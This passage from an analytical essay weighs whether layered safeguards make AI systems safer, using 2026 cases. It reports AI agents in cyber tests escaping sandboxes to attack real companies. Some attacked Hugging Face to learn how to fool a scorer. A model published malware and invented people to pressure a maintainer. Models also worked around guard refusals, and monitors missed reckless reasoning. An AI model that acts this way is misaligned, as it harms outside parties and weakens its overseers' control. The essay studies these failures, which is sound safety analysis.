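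The scanner was dangerous because it ran where it could access valuable credentials, and CrowdStrike's program had similarly privileged access. LiteLLM could have gotten nearly all the benefit of the scan by running it somewhere without access to those credentials. LiteLLM has since added isolated environments to its release process.

PyPI also recommends waiting, for instance three days, before installing a new version of any package, so that researchers have time to find malware. This delays urgent security fixes too, so PyPI advises combining the wait with a tool that lets those fixes through.

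### Approving one request after another

Until 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change. In March Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

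This looks much like alarm fatigue in hospital nurses, and here inattention can't have caused the extra requests. Tiredness could still explain part of the decline. The testers were also working on a practice project, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at risk.

Many users had found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for some kind of command, and many of these permissions allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. This fits Norman's warning that people defeat safeguards that get in their way.

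Anthropic responded by letting the guard model make most of these decisions. It first offered this as an option called auto mode, then made it the default from 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. While auto mode is on, the guard ignores the broadest standing permissions.

In the experiment, the guard blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The company sells the product and designed the test, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different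 kinds of work.

A second check by a person would have added very little, raising the share of the commands stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the guard missed, or about 5 percent. At their overall rate, they would have rejected about 16. People and the guard apparently find some of the same commands hard to judge, just as the 27 programmers had trouble with the same parts of their problem.

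But the testers saw every request, and nearly all were harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the guard performs as it did in March. If a person reviewed only the actions the guard would otherwise block, about one request in six would be dangerous. People might well read those requests properly, but they would never see the dangerous actions the guard missed.

People also seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are presumably about quality rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A programmer who reads every command carefully may do better than the guard, and in March Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such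 a programmer.

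## Have safety tests of AI systems caused accidents?

In 2026, tests of how well AI models could break into computers led several models to attack real companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, each reported cases from their own testing.

Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn which safeguards it needs. A filter that blocks attacks would also hide whether the model can carry them out, so testers usually switch it off, much as the staff at Chernobyl blocked the emergency cooling system for their test. With the filter off, safety depends mostly on the *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that normally has no route to the internet. In the 2026 cases, the sandbox failed, someone had set it up wrongly, or the testers had deliberately opened it.

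### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and attack weaknesses in software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and action checks that it uses in its public products.

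Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live dataset servers. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused accounts and systems belonging to customers of other companies, and later gained extensive access to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked into the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

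They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

The agents could already produce passing answers without doing the work, but they assumed the automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues explain that this assumption was wrong, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' belief in a safeguard that didn't exist therefore helped cause the attack. A real check might have had the same effect, since it would have given them the same reason to look for a way around it.

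OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. This happened around training runs, not cyber tests.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had knocked out a shared service, staff found that someone or something had gained an administrator's control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

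The managers responsible for such incidents did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

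In these exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environment. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The Claude models kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring.

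The harm differed between the three cases. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and took credentials and several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, published a malicious software package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the company's credentials from the scanner, so the attacker got in through a security tool, as with Trivy in March. A third model, built for research, broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

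No alarm went off to alert Anthropic to the six bad runs. The evidence was in the transcripts, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of them. If it had read a random tenth of the 141,006 transcripts, it would have had slightly less than an even chance of finding at least one of the six.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the special search missed and staff found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In a letter about the cases disclosed in July, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. The January case strengthens that criticism, since it went unnoticed for about seven months.

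### AISI, Meta and Google

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes one case in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. AISI's technical report,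 which Willison (2026) quotes, says that no real-world harm resulted, to the best of AISI's knowledge.

AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended the tests. OpenAI had announced its own incident four days before these runs began, which was arguably reason enough to postpone a test on the open internet. But OpenAI's problem was different, because its agents had broken out of a closed environment, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe.

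Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions during tests that involved Irregular. Kumari counts an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

Testing doesn't always cause such accidents. METR (2026), which also evaluates AI agents, said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

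### Normal accidents or plain mistakes?

Anthropic's cases don't fit Perrow's theory well. One open connection exposed the real companies, and someone could have found it by checking before the test. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to step in. At AISI, the connection wasn't a mistake.

The OpenAI case comes closer to a normal accident. The agents had impossible tasks, training that had rewarded cooperation, a shared service and a wrong idea about the scorer, and these factors mattered much more together than separately. OpenAI called it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is nearly Perrow's definition. But a normal accident also requires tight coupling, and OpenAI had two weeks to act between the June alarm and the break-in. Hopkins argued that better management could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and his argument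 applies better to the OpenAI case.

"Configuration error" also oversimplifies what happened at Anthropic. In July the company described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an *alignment* failure, meaning a fault in how the model itself was inclined to behave. The models had said in their written reasoning that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave a similar account: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

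By then, though, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model admitted more often that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its replays.

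Both explanations are needed. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Mythos 5 kept going despite strong signs that they were real. A careful human tester who found the same connection open would probably have stopped and asked.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The developers' main reply is that their products have protections the tests lacked. In OpenAI's later experiments, its ordinary product setup made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the guard model in Claude Code would have blocked two. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

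The companies made these estimates themselves, after the attacks, when they already understood how the attacks worked. The estimates are still good evidence that the public versions would have been much safer. With the filters on the public version of Opus 4.7, the same attack would probably not have happened in ordinary use.

Mythos 5 is different because Anthropic's approved partners also use it without cyber safeguards. According to Kumari, when Anthropic replayed the AISI run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack on the software project 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told the target was a real person unconnected to the test. A partner who gave it a hard task and an internet connection might well have had a similar accident.

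OpenAI's research model, which was never going to reach customers, also misbehaved outside cyber tests. Some of the incidents in May began with ordinary training tasks, including one about filling in a spreadsheet. During training that month, agents also used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Cancelling the cyber tests would have prevented the July attack in the form it took, but the model would still have had the same tendencies.

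The tests also revealed these habits while the companies could still do something about them. One of the investigators of the OpenAI case called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. But it isn't clear that the newer models are safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved through better training or become better at recognising a test. If they behave well because they recognise the test, the results are weak evidence of how they will behave outside one.

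### What the developers changed

Some of the changes remove a hazard. OpenAI took the shared service out of its test environment and shut down the research model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to confirm that each task has a solution. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may turn out to be false.

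These changes also have a drawback. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may show less of what a model could do for them. Anthropic therefore still allows some tests with internet access, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

Other changes add layers of safeguards. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now has monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions, and it estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the people on call in June would probably have had to stop the run.

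A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it watches. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Human reviewers can also miss real problems, and Anthropic's had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will therefore work only if its alerts are accurate enough for staff to keep taking them seriously.

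Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This would reveal many weak points, but it means asking a model to attempt the escape that the sandbox is meant to prevent, and the second sandbox has to hold if the first one fails.

### The cost of the pause

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It soon restarted internal tests and had resumed external ones by 31 August, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days. Reuters puts it at "several weeks".

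The pause suspended a safeguard, because outside testers could not check Anthropic's unreleased models for dangerous computer skills. If the company held back a model until testing resumed, the main effect was a delay. If it released one without those tests, users and everyone else relied more on Anthropic's own checks. The company gave no estimate of either effect.

Stopping the tests was almost certainly right at first, because Anthropic had just learned that models were attacking real companies and didn't yet know how many. A long halt would have been much harder to justify, since without these tests developers could release a dangerous model with weak filters, or block harmless work because they didn't know what the model could do.

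## Can more layers make an AI system less safe overall?

They could, but nobody has shown that the filters and monitors around a current AI model do more harm than good. By the general test above, a new layer helps only if (1 + b)λq′r + s is less than λq. For AI systems, researchers have measured some of these quantities and can only guess at others:

| Quantity | Meaning for an AI system | Evidence so far |
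|---|---|---|
| λ | Dangerous requests or actions a year | Little that outsiders can check |
| q | Share that the existing safeguards miss | Measured in tests, but hardly in real use |
| r | Share of those misses that the new layer misses too | Measured for a few layers |
| s | Accidents a year that the new layer causes | Individual cases, but no rate |
| q′ | Miss rate of the old safeguards once people rely on the new one | Experiments, mostly on other kinds of work |
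| b | Extra risk that people take because of the new layer | Guesswork |

### What filters stop and what they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first filters against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

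A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced the numbers that go into the formula. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, a separate AI model, and the system combines the scores from both stages.

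The researchers paid people to attack this system and three others. Each attacker looked for one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk weakness if it made the model answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter system | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
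|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small filter model, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe, then a separate model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the earlier design cost about as much to run as the 2025 filters, the newest system adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. Its safety record is good but short. A system no better than the earlier design would have about a 15 percent chance of a result this favourable. Nobody found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such strategies against the system in the third row, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

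The newest system would refuse about one real request in 2,000, and some of those refusals would be correct. The mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work, as with Fable 5's biology filters. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filter models did.

Training a model to refuse has a similar drawback. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2 percent of the most dangerous biology questions, down from 5.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2 percent of harmless ones, up from 1.1 percent. The drawback is far larger for defenders in computer security, who use working demonstrations of software weaknesses to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks asking for such a demonstration under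 its normal safeguards, and 92 percent under the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers have it use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

All these tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model. They don't show how many attacks the safeguards have prevented, because nobody knows how many of the people who tried to get that help would have gone on to hurt anyone.

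The same layer can also help much less on a safer model. In simulated office work, OpenAI tested an instruction to ask the user before taking certain consequential actions. For Sol, the instruction cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, so r was about 0.43. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, so r was about 0.88, and a difference that small could be chance. The instruction has little downside, so it's probably still worth having on Astra. A layer that caused accidents of its own would be much harder to justify on Astra than on Sol.

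### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one AI model checks another, r depends on how often both are wrong about the same things, and AI models often are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces the squared error by only about 15 percent, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent.

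Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem because the right answer is fixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. The study attributes this gap to shared errors, though weaker models outvoting the best one must also have contributed.

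At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is more useful to a safety system than to an exam candidate, because the system can stop an action when any one model flags it. But false alarms then add up, as they did with the two smoke detectors. If 15 models each wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would block about 14 percent.

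A better guard may also be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors if they were more accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base design. A developer who replaces a weak guard with a strong one will still usually gain, because the strong one makes fewer errors in total, but the gain will be smaller than the guard's own test scores suggest.

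These studies used exams and forecasts, which differ from a guard's job. The most relevant evidence comes from the jailbreak filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that two filter models' scores were more correlated with each other than a probe's scores were with a separate filter model's. Combining the probe with one filter model also stopped more attacks than combining the two filter models, and used less compute. For the same reason, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its training of the filters. So adding a layer that works differently seems more useful than adding another model that reads the same text.

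### One person and one AI model

Many proposed safeguards pair a model with a person. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to the conclusion, drawn from a laboratory safety test, that AI models are unsafe because none could identify more than 70 percent of hazards. He argues that a mediocre model can still be a useful second check. In his example, a person misses 20 percent of hazards and a model misses 40 percent, so together they miss only 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4).

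That figure is a projection, and it assumes that their misses are independent. Radpour warns that errors can become correlated when people defer to a model that is wrong, but he doesn't work out the effect. If ρ is the correlation between the person's misses and the model's, then

chance that both miss = 0.08 + ρ√(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.08 + 0.196ρ

The last column below also assumes that the person, knowing the model is there, becomes careless and catches a quarter fewer hazards, and that these extra misses are random. In one of the chemical plant experiments, people with a human partner found a quarter fewer failures.

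| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Reduction from 20% | Both miss if the person also catches a quarter fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.1% | 80% | 13.1% |
| 0 (Radpour's example) | 8.0% | 60% | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 40% | 18.9% |
| 0.4 | 15.8% | 21% | 21.9% |
| 0.6 | 19.8% | 1% | 24.8% |

At the highest possible correlation, about 0.61, the model misses everything the person misses, so it catches nothing extra. But if the person also becomes this careless, the pair does worse than one attentive person once the correlation exceeds about 0.27.

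Radpour expects the correlation to be low because a model doesn't get tired or stop noticing a hazard it sees every day. This is a good argument about lapses of attention but a weaker one about hazards that are hard to recognise. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands gives one real estimate, a correlation of about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the guard's. However, the testers approved so many of the commands that the highest possible value was about 0.14. A low correlation can therefore occur alongside a large overlap, so it's safer to measure r directly.

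An even better test is to compare the whole team with and without the model, because the result then includes any carelessness the model causes. Radpour cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 percent when doctors had AI support. That reduction of about 45 percent is large, though smaller than the 60 percent in his own example.

### When a block provokes a workaround

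OpenAI measured how often models try to get around a block. It put them in simulated office tasks just after a guard had refused an action and told them not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Sol usually repeated much the same command, but in 0.3 percent of runs it exploited a gap in the guard's setup.

When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for another way in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI says that most of these situations were low-stakes and that its other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. These rates therefore can't be used as s, which counts accidents. Estimating s from them would require knowing how often the guard blocks an action in real use, and how often the workaround does more damage than the original action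 would have done.

### False confidence

Two papers from 2026 argue that safety measures can give AI developers too much confidence. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch to AI development in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. In their account, commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release without a disaster seems to prove that the last precautions were enough. Warnings get lost between departments, and outside overseers grow too close to the companies. A developer could therefore complete all its safety processes and still drift towards an accident.

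Barkett and colleagues rely mostly on an analogy with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also admit that AI companies know more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Researchers' resignations and rewritten safety policies could be signs of drift, but they could equally show that companies are learning, and the paper concedes that "consistency is not proof".

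They also cite the attack on Hugging Face. It shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but that alone doesn't show complacency. The June decision to let a test continue after a security alarm fits their account better, though it may have been an ordinary misjudgment.

Researchers could test whether AI companies are learning or drifting by reading successive versions of each company's safety policy and seeing what the changes followed. Changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting.

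Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that an organisation may multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and ignore the risk, which gives it a false sense of control. Radpour's 8 percent would be an example if someone relied on it without checking that the failures were independent. The paper also argues that safe components don't guarantee a safe system, and lists leaving safety to guard models and filters as one way AI developers forget this.

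Most of their cases are also past disasters, but one involves an AI system with a human backup. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although video from inside the car cast doubt on how well anyone in that seat could have served as a backup. The case is direct evidence that a person watching an automatic system may be a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show that test cars are safer without a safety driver.

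Neither paper compares developers that have many safeguards with those that have few. Both give good reasons to look for false confidence, but neither estimates how much there is.

### Do safeguards lead to riskier releases?

The release of GPT-6 Astra depended on safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model as the company's first with "Critical" ability in computer security. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model. The company began releasing it two days later, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

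The safeguards therefore allowed a more dangerous model to reach the public, which is how overcompensation begins. Total risk rose if the danger grew faster than the protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts in computer security and Sol refused 59 percent, so about a fifth as many got through with Astra. The test probably overstates Astra's resistance, because OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts was designed to defeat earlier models, according to the system card.

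On these figures, better refusals would bring no net gain if attackers could do five times as much harm with Astra as with Sol. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, about two and a half times as many as Sol, which solved 34. On OpenAI's test of breaking out of sandbox software, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. Nobody knows how to convert such scores into harm. OpenAI also had filters and monitors behind the refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the strongest features for a small group of testers. The calculation therefore doesn't estimate Astra's total risk, but it shows how quickly greater capability can offset a large improvement in a safeguard.

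There is also evidence that developers don't treat safeguards as permission to release anything. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it gave this and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, held back a large training run until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model and Anthropic's pause in cyber tests are further evidence.

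These delays were costly, but they fit both explanations. Astra's delay ended once OpenAI considered the new safeguards good enough, 27 days after its first warning. A careful company would behave that way, and so would one that used safeguards to justify releases it would otherwise have refused. To tell them apart, we would need to know how much risk a developer accepts before and after it has a new safeguard. Anthropic's broad biology filter for Fable 5 is a second case of a filter bringing a release forward, but two cases are far too few to estimate b.

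### The case for several layers

OpenAI argues that a lapse in one layer matters little, because someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with many steps. If there are ten steps and each request has a 50% chance of getting through, only about one attacker in 1,000 would get help with all ten on the first try.

That protection shrinks quickly if attackers can try again. With three tries at each step, about one in four attackers would succeed. A jailbreak that works on every question is worse, because it defeats the defence at all ten steps, just as a common cause can disable every backup. This is why Cunningham and colleagues had their attackers look for a single strategy that worked on all eight questions.

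The argument for layers is strongest when they do different jobs. Refusals and filters force an attacker to make many attempts, which gives the company time to notice and ban the account. Neither layer has to be nearly perfect for this to work. Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, whereas a guard approves each action beforehand. A slow check by the monitor therefore doesn't hold up the work, but the agent may do some damage before the monitor stops it.

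A developer could set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI already writes an internal report on its safeguards before a release like Astra's and publishes a summary without the details that would help attackers. Outsiders can't check much of the argument from the summary.

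Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning someone to attack such an argument. They warn that a critic who lacks independence, information or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. A critic with all three could ask for data that developers rarely publish, such as how often a filter blocks defenders during a real attack and whether staff check less carefully once a monitor is running. The critic could also ask whether the company would have released the model without the new layer.
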